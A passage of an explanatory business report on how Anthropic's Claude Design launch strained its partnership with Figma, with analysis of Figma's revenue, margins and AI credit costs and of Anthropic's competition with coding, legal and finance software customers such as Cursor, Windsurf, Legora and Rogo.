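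No public evidence shows that Krieger passed Figma's confidential information to Anthropic or used it in building Claude Design. By Parrott's account, the tool began with his discovery that Claude designs better in HTML, which didn't require any such information. The parts of Claude Design that most resemble Figma, such as a shared canvas and comments attached to elements, had been visible for years to anyone with a Figma account. Field, who had the most reason to suspect Krieger, praised him. Confidential information could still have helped Anthropic without leaving any trace in the product, since knowing what Figma planned to charge for AI, or which products its board worried about, could help a competitor decide what to build. But that is true of any director in Krieger's position, so suspecting him would require more specific evidence.

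### What Field said, and how it became public

On 20 April, the Monday after the launch, Field spoke at an invitation-only event about AI. The Decoder, following The Information, reports that it was held at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Andrew Reed, a Sequoia partner and Figma director, asked him about Anthropic. Reed had joined Figma's compensation committee in the same month as Krieger. He must have already known at least the outline of the story, and his question gave Field an opening to tell it. Konrad called the question loaded.

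Field first called Krieger "a great guy" who had been "awesome on the board". He then said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications."

Many in the audience would have recognised the wording. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, Altman returned within days, and the phrase became an industry joke. Field changed "his" to "their" and left out the reference to the board, but the match is too close to be an accident. The allusion let him make a serious accusation with some humour. It would also have stung at Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and which presents itself as a company people can trust.

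The phrase Field borrowed from OpenAI's statement is vague. He accused Anthropic of a lack of candour without identifying a false statement, and in the remarks quoted in the press he did not say whether he meant the partnership talks, the months of work before them, or something else. In The Information's later account, Anthropic first described a limited tool and then a fuller one. That inconsistency is an obvious explanation for his accusation, but the link is an inference from two separate reports. Field also left out the original phrase's reference to the board, which changed its meaning. OpenAI's statement concerned what an executive had told his own directors, while Field was speaking about another company. His compliment to Krieger also makes it hard to read the remark as a charge that Krieger had deceived his colleagues as a Figma director.

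The quotation is reliable. Konrad confirmed the remarks about Krieger with two people who had been in the room, and The Information reported the criticism of Anthropic in June. In late July, the Wall Street Journal attributed its account of the criticism to people who had attended, according to 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), a summary by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. The Journal also named one attendee, Sarah Sachs, who leads AI work at the note-taking company Notion. Three newsrooms reporting the same remark is reassuring evidence that Field made it, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. Their agreement is not evidence that Anthropic had misled him.

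In public, Field was milder. He discussed Krieger's resignation on stage for a podcast episode that Hard Fork (2026) published on 17 June, and described the whole conversation as a "roller coaster". Five days later he recorded Stratechery's *An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI*. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked whether he had felt betrayed, particularly with an Anthropic executive on his board. "It's complicated," Field answered, without elaborating. Thompson suggested that Claude Design was foreseeable, since AI labs have strong reasons to want a direct relationship with users. Field replied that OpenAI had spent a period releasing products in every area before it cut back, and that Anthropic was going through something similar.

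An analyst and Figma's own annual report had both raised the danger of competition from Anthropic two months before the launch, so Field could hardly have called it unthinkable. His narrower complaint was about how Figma found out that its supplier had become a competitor.

### Did Anthropic mislead Figma, or change its mind?

Anthropic's public statements mostly concern whether Claude Design replaces Figma, and do not cover what the company told Figma in the weeks before the launch. Krieger has made the fullest statements. He told Sources in May that Anthropic releases its own products when they "say something new". He described Claude Design as a way for people like himself, who aren't designers, to make mock-ups with an agent. He argued that this differed from Figma's use for more polished production work and collaboration. He added that it "would be a tragedy" if Anthropic's product were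 the only one in any field.

Krieger drew the boundary at polish and collaboration, which correspond closely to the two features that, according to The Information, Anthropic first told its partners would be missing. This could mean that Anthropic sincerely regarded the late additions as minor and thought the boundary still held. A Figma executive might reply that Anthropic had named the boundary, crossed it in the week of the launch, and kept citing it afterward.

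Konrad also reported that Anthropic had not expected a spat. There are several reasons why it might not have. Figma was already selling Make, so the two companies' products would have overlapped even without shared editing. Field had told investors in February that he was eager to work more closely with Anthropic. Anthropic had also invited Figma to take part in the launch, which would be a strange thing to do if it meant to deceive Figma, because Figma would discover the truth by launch day. The best reply is that a partial description could help Anthropic get Figma's endorsement, and that a partner finds it awkward to pull out once it has prepared its announcement. However, Anthropic did tell Figma before the launch, while Figma could still pull out.

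A late change of plan would explain much of this without dishonesty, and it fits what is known about how Labs works. Sources reported that the group works in two-week sprints and decides after each one what to do next, so several weeks before the launch the features may have been at least one full sprint from settled. Anthropic said in January that Labs tests unpolished versions with early users and expands whatever succeeds. Parrott wrote that Claude Design took its current shape because colleagues kept finding uses he hadn't planned. The sharing features were also rough at launch, perhaps because the team added them in the last few weeks.

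Other details in Parrott's account are less helpful to Anthropic. His first users were product designers, and everything the tool made came with a link for sharing, so it overlapped with Figma from the beginning. He describes the tool growing into slides, emails and printed pages, mostly away from Figma's core business. That explains why Claude Design became broader, but not why it gained the features that upset Figma. Letting colleagues edit one another's work also takes some preparation, since the software has to control who may change what. Engineers who use Claude Code can build quickly, but somebody at Anthropic had probably decided on shared editing before the company told Figma about it.

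The people talking to Figma may not have been the people making that decision. In a fast-growing company, a partnerships manager can describe a product in good faith from a plan that the engineers have already abandoned. Figma would then have received an inaccurate description because of poor coordination. Field's word "they" covers this case too. His complaint would still be reasonable, because a company asking another for its endorsement should make sure its description is current, or at least warn that the features might change.

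The published evidence makes it fairly likely that Figma learned of an important change very late, but it does not show that anyone at Anthropic lied. Whether anyone did depends on what Labs was planning when Anthropic first described the tool to Figma, and neither company has released anything from that time.

### Why Canva stayed

Canva also received an invitation and accepted it. The launch announcement included a quotation saying Canva had "loved collaborating with Anthropic" over the past couple of years, which Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic* attributes to Canva's chief executive, Melanie Perkins. The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership* described Claude Design as a deepening of a two-year partnership and reported that it used Canva's design engine. Anthropic's announcement gave Canva a smaller role, as a place to send finished drafts.

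Perkins said that drafts brought into Canva would become "fully editable and collaborative designs". In her description, Claude Design supplies the draft, and people edit and collaborate in Canva. The Information's sources said Anthropic had first described the tool in the same way, but the announcement that quoted Perkins also included the new group editing. Companies often agree on such quotations well before a launch, so Perkins may have approved hers when the tool still looked more limited. She may equally have seen the final version and thought the description still fair, since Canva's editor was far more capable.

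It is not publicly known whether Canva got the same late notice as Figma. If it did, it accepted the change, which was easier for Canva because it stood to gain users who started a draft in Claude. Figma's main customers are design teams that already do their early work in Figma, so a good drafting tool elsewhere takes some of that work away from Figma. Figma would also have found it hard to explain an endorsement of Claude Design to its shareholders, who were already nervous about AI. As far as is known, Canva had no Anthropic executive on its board, so it avoided the most personal part of the quarrel.

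Canva also competed with Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Canva announced Canva AI 2.0 at the same time, calling it the biggest launch in its history. The release let people design by conversation, as Claude Design does. Canva was competing with Anthropic for people's first drafts while inviting them to bring Anthropic's drafts to Canva. Its choice shows that a design company could accept some overlap in exchange for new users. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic was candid with Figma, because one partner may tolerate a surprise that another has good reason to resent. Staying also didn't keep Anthropic out of Canva's market. By the end of the year Anthropic was offering Claude Slides too, and presentations are among the things people most often make in Canva.

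## How has Figma fared since the launch, and what has it changed?

Figma's revenue grew slightly faster in the quarter after Anthropic released Claude Design than in the quarter before, and its published results through September show no large loss of customers. Its shares recovered over the summer but then fell back, ending November close to their launch-day level. By then investors were worried about both competition and the rising cost of running Figma's AI features.

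### What the launch-day fall measured

Figma's shares fell about 7% on 17 April. At a starting price of $20, a round number close to the real one, that is $1.40 a share. Figma had about 525 million shares on average in the first half of the year (Figma, 2026), so the fall would have removed roughly $735 million from its market value. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the news. If similar software shares had dropped 2% that day, only 5 points of the fall, or about $525 million, would have been specific to Figma. If they had risen 1%, the Figma-specific fall would have been 8 points.

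The $735 million fall in Figma's market value that Friday reflected how far investors had lowered their expectations of its future profits, either because they thought Figma would grow more slowly or because they thought it would have to spend more to keep its users. It didn't reflect business already lost, since Claude Design had been out for only a few hours and a customer with an annual contract could hardly have cancelled by the close of trading.

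A 7% move was also not very unusual for this stock. In March, an upgrade to Google's free design tool, Stitch, set off an 8.8% fall in one day, according to The Next Web. Price reports accompanying 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026) show that the shares rose about 7% on 15 October and fell nearly 8% the next day. However, the launch-day figure may understate the reaction to Claude Design, because news of the tool and of Mike Krieger's resignation from Figma's board had come out three days earlier.

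Most of the 2026 fall in Figma's share price came before Claude Design launched. *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI* (Jadeja, 2026) gives a price of $17.22 in late November, down 54% since the start of the year, which implies that the shares began 2026 at about $37. They were already near $23 in mid-February, so about $14 of the $20 fall had happened two months before the launch.

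Figma's shares recovered for a while after the launch. They jumped 13% in overnight trading when the company published its first-quarter results in May, according to *FIG Stock Surges Overnight* (Malik, 2026). They fell 16% after the second-quarter results in August, according to The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook*, but still traded between $23.29 and $30.62 in the 30 days to 4 September, according to Earnings Feed's *Figma, Inc*. The price then slid to $18.73 on 5 November and $17.22 by the end of the month. By December, someone who had bought on the day of the launch would have lost most or all of the large gain they had in August.

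### Revenue, retention and the customers the figures leave out

The table gives Figma's quarterly results, starting with the last quarter of 2025 for comparison. Figma reported that quarter in February 2026 and the next one in May 2026. The third-quarter figures come from Jadeja and EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Gross margin | Operating margin |
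|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $304 million | 40% | 86% | 14% |
| January–March 2026 | $333 million | 46% | 82% | 16% |
| April–June 2026 | $370 million | 48% | 85% | 10% |
| July–September 2026 | $391 million | 43% | 82% | 12% |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | $402–404 million | 33% | – | – |

Operating margin, unlike gross margin, also subtracts salaries, marketing and other running costs. Both are adjusted figures that exclude staff pay in shares, which came to $148 million in the second quarter. Including that pay, Figma made a net loss of $112 million. Quartz (2026) reported a loss of $142 million for the previous quarter.

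Figma's 46% growth in the first quarter is no evidence about Claude Design's effect, because the quarter ended on 31 March, 17 days before the launch. Many people nevertheless read the results, published in May, as Figma's answer to Claude Design. Dylan Field posted "Quick update: not dead", and PYMNTS's *After Claude Design Launched, Figma Raised Its Full-Year Outlook* cited a *Fast Company* finding that teams had not left. The higher forecast for the year is better evidence, because Figma published it four weeks after the launch. When an analyst asked on the May earnings call whether anything in the second quarter suggested a change in competition, Field replied that the call was about the first quarter, according to Figma (2026), and chief financial officer Praveer Melwani said he was confident in the forecast.

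Figma did well in the second quarter, the first real test since the launch. Revenue of $370.1 million was $20 million above the top of its forecast. Net dollar retention was 136%, the same as at the end of 2025. On the August call, Figma (2026) reported that about two thirds of customers paying more than $10,000 a year had added Full seats since their previous renewal. Some companies buy these seats so that people who aren't designers can use Figma Make. If Claude Design had been drawing many of those users at large companies away from Figma, fewer customers should have been adding seats.

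Some figures were weaker. Retention was down from 139% in March. The number of customers paying more than $10,000 a year grew 34%, down from 37% the quarter before. Revenue also responds slowly when people buy less, because customers usually pay in advance and Figma counts the money as revenue over the life of the subscription. Adding the change in these prepaid amounts to revenue gives a rough measure of what Figma billed. By that measure, growth in billings slowed from about 44% in the first quarter to about 34% in the second.

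The timing of a few big contracts can move that figure a lot, and the slowdown has another possible explanation unrelated to Anthropic. Figma changed its prices and packages in March 2025, which lifted its growth over the following year. Melwani had told investors in May that this boost was fading.

The retention figure also leaves out most of Figma's customers, because it covers only those who were paying more than $10,000 a year. Figma had 15,964 customers of that size in June. In March, before the launch, it had counted about 690,000 paying customers in total, up 54% from a year earlier. The large customers matter more to revenue, but a start-up with three seats is much more likely than a bank with 3,000 seats to try doing without Figma. In August Melwani said that Figma was also winning small customers faster, but he gave no new total.

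### Code and agents on the canvas

Figma has responded by bringing more of what Claude Design does onto its own canvas, where Figma is strongest. The main example is Code Layers, which it announced at its Config conference in June and which puts running code next to ordinary drawn screens in the same file. A team can turn a static sign-up page into a working one, place it beside two other versions, and change any of them by editing the code or moving things around. Field described it as Figma Make on the canvas. He argued that people working alone with AI agents get attached to their own ideas and stop listening to colleagues, so a shared place to compare working prototypes becomes more valuable. His point is fair for Claude Design, whose group editing is still basic, though Figma sells a shared canvas and so has an interest in making it.

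In May, Figma had also begun letting teams use Make on their real product code. Until then, Make had been mostly for prototypes, which left coding agents such as Claude Code to build the product. Field now wants customers to go from an idea to a finished product without leaving Figma. He cited 1Password, which makes a password manager, as a company that uses Figma all the way to code that ships.

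The third new product, the Figma agent, takes written requests and works directly on the canvas. It can draw variations of a screen, document a design system or make a small custom tool for the team. Field compared it to a capable design intern. A designer can take over at any point because the agent works in the same file with the same objects. Figma opened a test version to customers in June. By 31 July, more than half of the customers paying over $10,000 a year were using it every week, and Jadeja reports that the share had reached 65% by the end of October. The agent also brought in people who had not used Figma's AI before. More than a fifth of weekly AI credit users on paid plans used their credits only through the agent.

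These products changed who runs Figma's engineering. In August Field announced that the AI and editor teams would report directly to him while the company looked for a new chief technology officer. The previous one, Kris Rasmussen, moved to a technical role in which he would first work on the agent. The chief product officer, Yuhki Yamashita, left to take time off. Field did not suggest that Anthropic had anything to do with Yamashita's departure.

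Figma also kept its connections to other companies' agents. Use of the tool that sends outside work into Figma grew 75% in the second quarter, and by the end of October about a million people a week were using its MCP connector. These connections are useful protection because a team may still finish a design in Figma after someone starts it in a rival's tool. But Field told investors he would watch whether Figma's own agent reduces use of the connector, and he would clearly prefer customers to do the whole job in Figma.

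### Credits, and the cost of other companies' models

Figma began enforcing limits on AI credits on 18 March. The risk was that people would stop using the AI once it was no longer free. By the end of April, more than three quarters of the users on larger plans who had been over the limit were still using credits. By June, more than 80% of customers paying over $10,000 a year were using them weekly. Figma takes the 80% figure from the busiest week of the quarter, so the figure for a typical week would be lower.

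The credits helped, but they could not restore the margins of a company that sells only seats. Suppose a customer pays Figma $100 a month for seats, and hosting and support cost Figma $8. When the customer's staff start using AI features, Figma also has to pay model suppliers for the tokens.

| What happens | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats only, no AI use | $100 | $8 | $92 | 92% |
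| AI use within the included credits costs $10 in tokens | $100 | $18 | $82 | 82% |
| The customer buys $20 of extra credits, which cost $10 in tokens | $120 | $28 | $92 | 77% |
| Figma includes those extra credits in the seat price | $100 | $28 | $72 | 72% |
| Figma's own model takes over half the AI work for $4 instead of $10 | $100 | $22 | $78 | 78% |

When the customer buys extra credits, Figma earns as much gross profit as it did before AI, but its margin is lower than ever. This is why Melwani has told analysts that he watches gross profit in dollars, and why he has refused to name a minimum margin. Giving away credits is expensive because Figma loses the $20 and still has to pay for the tokens.

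In the second quarter, Figma's direct costs were $60 million, more than double the $28 million of a year earlier, while revenue rose by 48%. The company doesn't publish how much of these costs comes from models, or how much of its model spending goes to Anthropic. But Melwani named spending on running models as the largest reason that cash flow was weaker than the year before. Some of that money goes to Anthropic, which now sells a competing product, so Figma pays its rival more as Make succeeds with Claude running it.

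The gross margin rose from 82% to 85% that quarter, which Melwani attributed to the first full quarter of credit sales. That seems to be only part of the reason, because adjusted direct costs also fell slightly, from about $58 million to $56 million, even as more customers used AI. Figma must also have been getting the work done more cheaply. It sends easy tasks to cheaper models and shops around among suppliers.

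The improvement didn't last. An 82% margin on revenue of $391 million implies direct costs of about $70 million in the third quarter. Revenue had grown by $21 million since the second quarter, but direct costs had risen by about two thirds of that amount. The new products account for much of the increase in costs. In August, Melwani told investors that Figma wasn't charging for the agent, Code Layers or several other features during testing, though it had to pay for the models behind them.

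### Figma's own model

Figma's longer-term remedy is to train its own models. Field told analysts in August that this could include further training of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on design tasks. Figma can train such a model on its own design data, and then pay only for the computing time to run it, not for another company's tokens. Specialised models can also be faster, which matters when a designer is waiting for an agent to make a simple edit.

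By November the share of the work done by Figma's model had doubled, and EconoTimes also reported that users were undoing AI changes less often. Both are encouraging, but Figma has not published the share, and doubling from 5% to 10% would save much less than doubling from 30% to 60%. Melwani said the company would use its own model when it could get comparable results faster or more cheaply.

For now Figma's own model mostly handles work that depends on knowing Figma well, such as editing a design on the canvas. Field said in August that Figma still relied on the leading labs to build a finished design fully in code. Claude did that job in Make, and it probably uses the most tokens because it requires writing a whole working program. Figma's model can therefore reduce the company's bill to the labs quite a lot without ending its dependence on them for the hardest work.

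### Why the shares fell on good results

Figma's third-quarter results, published on 4 November, beat analysts' forecasts. Revenue was $391 million rather than the expected $376 million, and adjusted earnings per share were about 10 cents rather than 5. The company raised its revenue forecast for the year to almost $1.5 billion. The shares fell 7% in after-hours trading and were down about 10% the following afternoon.

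One reason was that Figma forecast growth of 33% for the fourth quarter, down from 43% in the third. This is not a very good explanation on its own, because analysts had expected only 28%, according to CNBC figures cited by EconoTimes, and Figma tends to forecast cautiously. It predicted growth of 40% for the second quarter and 36% for the third, and beat both forecasts by 7 or 8 points.

The margin was probably more important. Gross margin had fallen back to 82%, from 86% a year earlier, and Figma was about to make its AI cheaper by giving customers more credits at unchanged prices. Melwani told CNBC that this might reduce revenue in the near term. Investors who had hoped that credits would turn AI into a profitable second business now had to wait longer. The headline of BFM Bourse's *Figma sacrifie ses revenus pour conquérir l'IA, Wall Street sanctionne* ("Figma sacrifices revenue to win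 in AI, Wall Street punishes it") gave the same explanation for the fall in Figma's shares.

Melwani had prepared investors for this in October. He told Reuters, in an interview KSL published as *Figma CFO says design platform willing to put margins on the line*, that he didn't know whether the gross margin would ever return to the low 90s, and that he would accept a lower one to reach a much larger market. He expected Figma to be able to raise prices later. The article presents the spending partly as a way to compete with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic.

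Investors were also wary of software companies. A week earlier, shares in ServiceNow, which sells software for running company operations, had fallen 27% after it raised its forecast for the year. Jadeja puts Figma's share price at 38 times expected annual earnings, Atlassian's at 25 and Adobe's at 8. By this measure, investors expect very little growth from Adobe, Figma's oldest large competitor. Figma's shares were still priced for fast growth, and such shares tend to fall sharply when that growth looks likely to cost more.

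### What Figma says about Anthropic now

Field has been more careful in front of investors than he was at the private event in April, where he questioned Anthropic's candour. On the May call he said Figma obviously couldn't dismiss Anthropic, because Anthropic could train its own models and combine them with its products. He added that Anthropic was doing a lot of things, and "we'll see what remains their focus". Melwani gave Reuters nearly the same answer about Claude Design, so the two had probably agreed on it beforehand.

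In the same reply Field said he was "very, very thankful" for Figma's partnership with Google and praised its Gemini models. Like Anthropic, Google supplies models and has a competing design tool, and its tool had caused a bigger one-day fall in Figma's shares. Field said he hadn't seen Google's product gain ground, but he didn't say the same about Anthropic's. Earlier in the call he had said that some new tools would complement Figma and others would compete with it directly, and that Figma tried to work out which were which by talking to its partners. That remark sounds somewhat reproachful after what had happened in April.

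By August, Field sounded more confident. When an analyst asked why Figma was doing well in a market crowded with products such as Claude Design, Field replied that the tools solved different problems. Some were mainly for coding, and others suited individuals or small teams. He said that building software at scale was different from making things anyone in a company might want, such as "bathroom signs or greeting cards", and that Figma was made for professional designers.

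This defence fits what reviewers found about Claude Design's weaknesses, but it is in tension with Figma's own account of its growth. On that same August call, Melwani cited as a success a very large technology company where engineers now held more paid seats than designers. If Figma's advantage is mainly with professional designers, much of its recent growth has come from people for whom that advantage is smaller.

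Neither Figma nor Anthropic has announced an end to their partnership. In August Field said that Figma was still working with the leading labs, expected to continue in the immediate future, and was grateful for those partnerships, but he didn't name the labs. Figma probably still buys Claude, because Claude was already running in Make and Field was describing that kind of work. The connections that let Claude read and write Figma files also seem to still be available, since Figma has been promoting their use with every coding agent it can.

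Figma now talks about the relationship differently. In February, Field welcomed closer work with Anthropic. In October, when Figma announced new partnerships with agent platforms in India, Reuters named OpenCode, Meta's Muse and the Indian company Sarvam AI. Anthropic already had a connection with Figma and didn't need a new announcement, but Figma was clearly adding alternatives.

### Has Claude Design hurt Figma?

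The strongest evidence that Claude Design hasn't hurt Figma comes from large customers, who kept adding seats and buying credits after April. Melwani reported in August that the share of revenue Figma kept from existing customers, before counting any extra spending, was stable in the mid to high 90s in percentage terms. Constellation Research's *Figma makes its AI case as it gains wallet share* found that analysts on the May call mostly asked about competition and were unconvinced by Field's optimism. Two more quarters of growth above 40% have since justified that optimism, at least for 2026.

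But those quarters don't show what will happen next. Anthropic didn't add Claude Design to its free plan until 16 September, so anyone could use it without paying for only the last two weeks of the third quarter. Many customers also renew once a year, so some who bought Figma in the spring won't decide until next spring whether they still need as many seats. And growth figures don't include the customers Figma would have won if Claude Design didn't exist. Revenue could have grown 48% in a quarter when it would otherwise have grown 52%.

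The Next Web describes a disagreement about the longer term. Field argues that when AI makes code easy to produce, design is what distinguishes one product from another, so design tools become more valuable. The counterargument is that the same models are making design easy to produce too. Both arguments can be true of different customers. A company with a demanding design team may spend more on Figma, while a founder who needs a decent-looking prototype may spend nothing.

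The best-supported reading so far is that Figma has kept growing by accepting thinner margins. It is selling much more than a year ago, and its gross profit rose 40% in the second quarter and roughly 36% in the third. Margins were already falling in 2025 because Figma's own AI features were popular and expensive to run, so Claude Design is not the main cause. But competition makes the margins harder to restore. Melwani plans to win users with low prices now and raise prices later, and it will be difficult to charge much more for AI prototypes while Google and Anthropic both offer them free.

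## Which other customers does Anthropic compete with?

Besides design, Anthropic sells products that compete with its customers in coding, law, finance and workplace chat. Coding is the oldest case and the only one with much evidence of lost business. In the other fields, most public judgments about the products' effect come from executives with a stake in the matter.

| Customer | What it sells | Anthropic's competing product | Overlap | Effect so far |
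|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | AI code editor and agents | Claude Code, February 2025 | Very large | Grew fast, but some big customers moved spending to Claude Code |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | AI coding assistant | Claude Code, February 2025 | Large | Claude Code passed it in revenue |
| Amp | AI coding agent | Claude Code, February 2025 | Very large | Unknown, as its sales are private |
| Harvey and Legora | AI software for lawyers | Claude for Legal, May 2026 | Partial | Unclear |
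| Rogo | AI software for bankers | Finance agents, May 2026 | Partial | One bank team reportedly switched to Claude |
| Salesforce | Slack, its assistant Slackbot, and business agents | Claude Tag, 2026 | Large for Slackbot | Worried employees, but no measured loss |

### Claude Code and the coding companies

Cursor is a code editor in which AI models write and change code at the programmer's request. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said of Anthropic in January 2025, "We are without a doubt their largest customer." Schmalbach (2026) recalls the remark in *Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?* and adds that Anthropic did not then have enough chips to handle all of Cursor's traffic.

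The following month Anthropic released Claude Code. It ran in a terminal, while Cursor was a full editor, so a programmer could sensibly use both. But each product charged programmers to have Claude write code, and as agents took over more of the work, programmers needed an editor less.

Claude Code's annualised revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). It had passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion by June. Growth then nearly stopped for a month. The data firm TickerTrends estimated about $15.1 billion on 10 August.

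Cursor also grew quickly for more than a year after Anthropic, its supplier, became its competitor. In April 2026 The Information reported that Cursor's revenue had passed an annual pace of $2.7 billion and that its margins had turned positive. Ramp (2026), which issues corporate cards and can see what its customers buy, found that Cursor's share of businesses in its generative AI category had risen from 3% to 25% in two years. By the end of that April, though, Claude Code was nearly four times Cursor's size.

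Cursor had moved most customers to usage-based pricing, and by July some were refusing to pay when their contracts came up for renewal. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consultancy that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage and settled for $250,000. The drug company Sanofi faced a fivefold increase. Its chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said he might not renew because "I get a better deal with Claude Code", though a customer negotiating a price has good reason to say that publicly.

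The consultancy also expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, after paying almost nothing the year before. That is 40 times what it agreed to pay Cursor, so it can't have been drawn to Anthropic's products simply by a smaller total bill. The firm was buying far more AI work than before, and nearly all the additional spending went to Anthropic. Some of the other customers Constantin cites had left Anthropic's and Cursor's tools for open-source harnesses, the programs that pass a model its instructions and carry out its commands, and had cut their coding bills by as much as 97%.

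By October Cursor belonged to SpaceX, which makes the Grok models and had agreed to pay $60 billion for the company. On 12 October Cursor introduced plans that include Grok but charge separately for Claude, at Anthropic's list prices. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If a developer on the $30 monthly plan sends it 100,000 tokens of code and gets 5,000 tokens back, the request costs 50 cents. Forty such requests in a day cost $20, while the same requests to Grok would use the plan's prepaid allowance.

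Schmalbach, who sells his own coding tool, expects many Cursor users to stop using Claude and thinks Anthropic has lost Cursor as its biggest customer. He is probably right that users will move away from Claude, but the shift will be gradual because existing subscribers keep their included Claude usage until they change plans. Cursor's price makes it a poor example of a company ruined by its supplier. Its case does suggest that a customer in its position may eventually need an owner with its own models.

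GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns, was the best-known coding assistant before Cursor and Claude Code. It offers Claude among other models. Claude Code has passed both Copilot and Cursor in revenue, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Microsoft can bear this more easily than a startup could because Copilot is a small part of its business and most programmers still keep their code on GitHub, whichever agent writes it.

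Amp is much more exposed. It sells a coding agent very similar to Claude Code, has bought models from Anthropic for years, and has no other large business. Its chief executive, Quinn Slack, told The Information that if the AI model race had just one winner, that company could "push around and stomp their customers". Slack competes with Claude Code and would benefit if programmers came to distrust Anthropic. His warning also depends on one company winning the race, which had not happened when he spoke. TickerTrends estimated that OpenAI's Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Claude Code grew 5.2%.

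The market has still become concentrated. In *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, Rojas (2026) reported in November that two companies took 70% of what businesses spent on AI coding, and that one of them had most of the market and was still pulling ahead. Claude Code's revenue is so large that Anthropic must be one of the two, and probably the leader. Having a second strong supplier helps Amp buy models, because Amp can threaten to switch, but it helps much less with selling Amp's agent, because both suppliers sell agents too.

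### Why Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf made an AI code editor similar to Cursor. In early June 2025, it announced that Anthropic had sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Windsurf also did not get the Claude 4 models when they came out in May. The American Bazaar noted that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin, an agent made by the startup Cognition, all seemed to have them on launch day.

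Windsurf stopped offering the Claude 3 models to free users. Customers who wanted Claude Sonnet 4 had to connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity and Anthropic had refused, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Windsurf quickly found other companies that could run the older models, but none for Claude 4.

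When Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, it first said it was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then confirmed that the main reason was press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited limited computing capacity.

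Capacity was certainly short, as Cursor's experience in January had shown. The shortage explains why Anthropic had to give some customer less, but not why it chose Windsurf. Kaplan's main reason explains the choice better. Anthropic went on supplying Cursor, which also competed with Claude Code, so the cut does not look like an attempt to protect its own coding tool from competition. Windsurf also got its Claude models back after OpenAI's purchase fell through in July 2025 and Cognition bought the company, which fits Kaplan's explanation.

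Other customers still had reason to worry. Windsurf lost much of its supply because of a takeover that neither company had confirmed when Anthropic acted, and that never happened. Windsurf had not broken any published rule, and offering to pay more did not help.

Anthropic has not applied Kaplan's reasoning consistently since then. Schmalbach writes that in January 2026 Anthropic cut off developers at xAI, which created Grok. But Anthropic still sells Claude to Cursor, which now belongs to Grok's owner. It may do so because Cursor's users are too valuable to give up.

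### Lawyers and bankers

In May 2026 Anthropic released Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business, and a set of agents for financial services. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) reports that The Information counted 13 such tools, starting with Claude Code.

Harvey and Legora sell AI software that law firms and companies' legal departments use to research questions, review contracts and draft documents. Claude for Legal is a plugin that gives the ordinary Claude assistant instructions and connections for legal work. A company lawyer who wants a first check of a supplier's contract could probably get it from any of the three. A large law firm also needs to keep one client's files away from the lawyers acting for another, follow its house style, and show a client how it reached a conclusion. Those needs favour companies that have spent years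 selling to law firms, much as large design systems favour Figma.

Max Junestrand, Legora's chief executive, called Anthropic's legal tool a marketing device, though he granted that design was more exposed. Legora buys Claude and sells to lawyers, so he has to reassure customers and investors without offending a supplier. His concession about design did Legora no harm, since it doesn't sell design software, but it is plausible. Anyone can tell by looking whether a prototype is good enough to show a colleague, whereas a contract clause can look fine and still lose a lawsuit. Buyers of legal software therefore have more reason to pay for checking and for a supplier who knows the field.

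The tool can hurt Legora even as marketing. If it persuades a legal department to try ordinary Claude for three months before buying anything else, Legora loses three months of sales, even if the department chooses Legora afterwards.

Rogo sells AI software to investment banks. Anthropic's finance agents overlap most with Rogo in preparing pitch books, the presentations bankers use to win clients, and in reviewing companies' earnings. The agents also screen new customers' identities and reconcile ledgers, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Other departments of a bank do those jobs.

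Rogo says it serves a different need from Claude. Specialists usually say this when a supplier enters their market, and it may be true for much of what bankers do. But a team at one bank reportedly switched from Rogo to Claude, and evidently thought the needs were close enough. This is very thin evidence, because the team may have left over price or a poor experience with Rogo, and a bank can have dozens of teams that make such choices separately. It is also nearly all the public evidence of a customer lost in law or finance.

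Companies in this position told The Information how they planned to compete, according to a summary by PYMNTS. Some said their products suited the way their industries worked or met requirements for observability, the ability to see and record what an AI system did. Others offered a choice of models from several developers. Anthropic can match the first two advantages with enough effort, but it is unlikely to offer that choice of models because it would have to sell its rivals' products.

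### Salesforce and Microsoft

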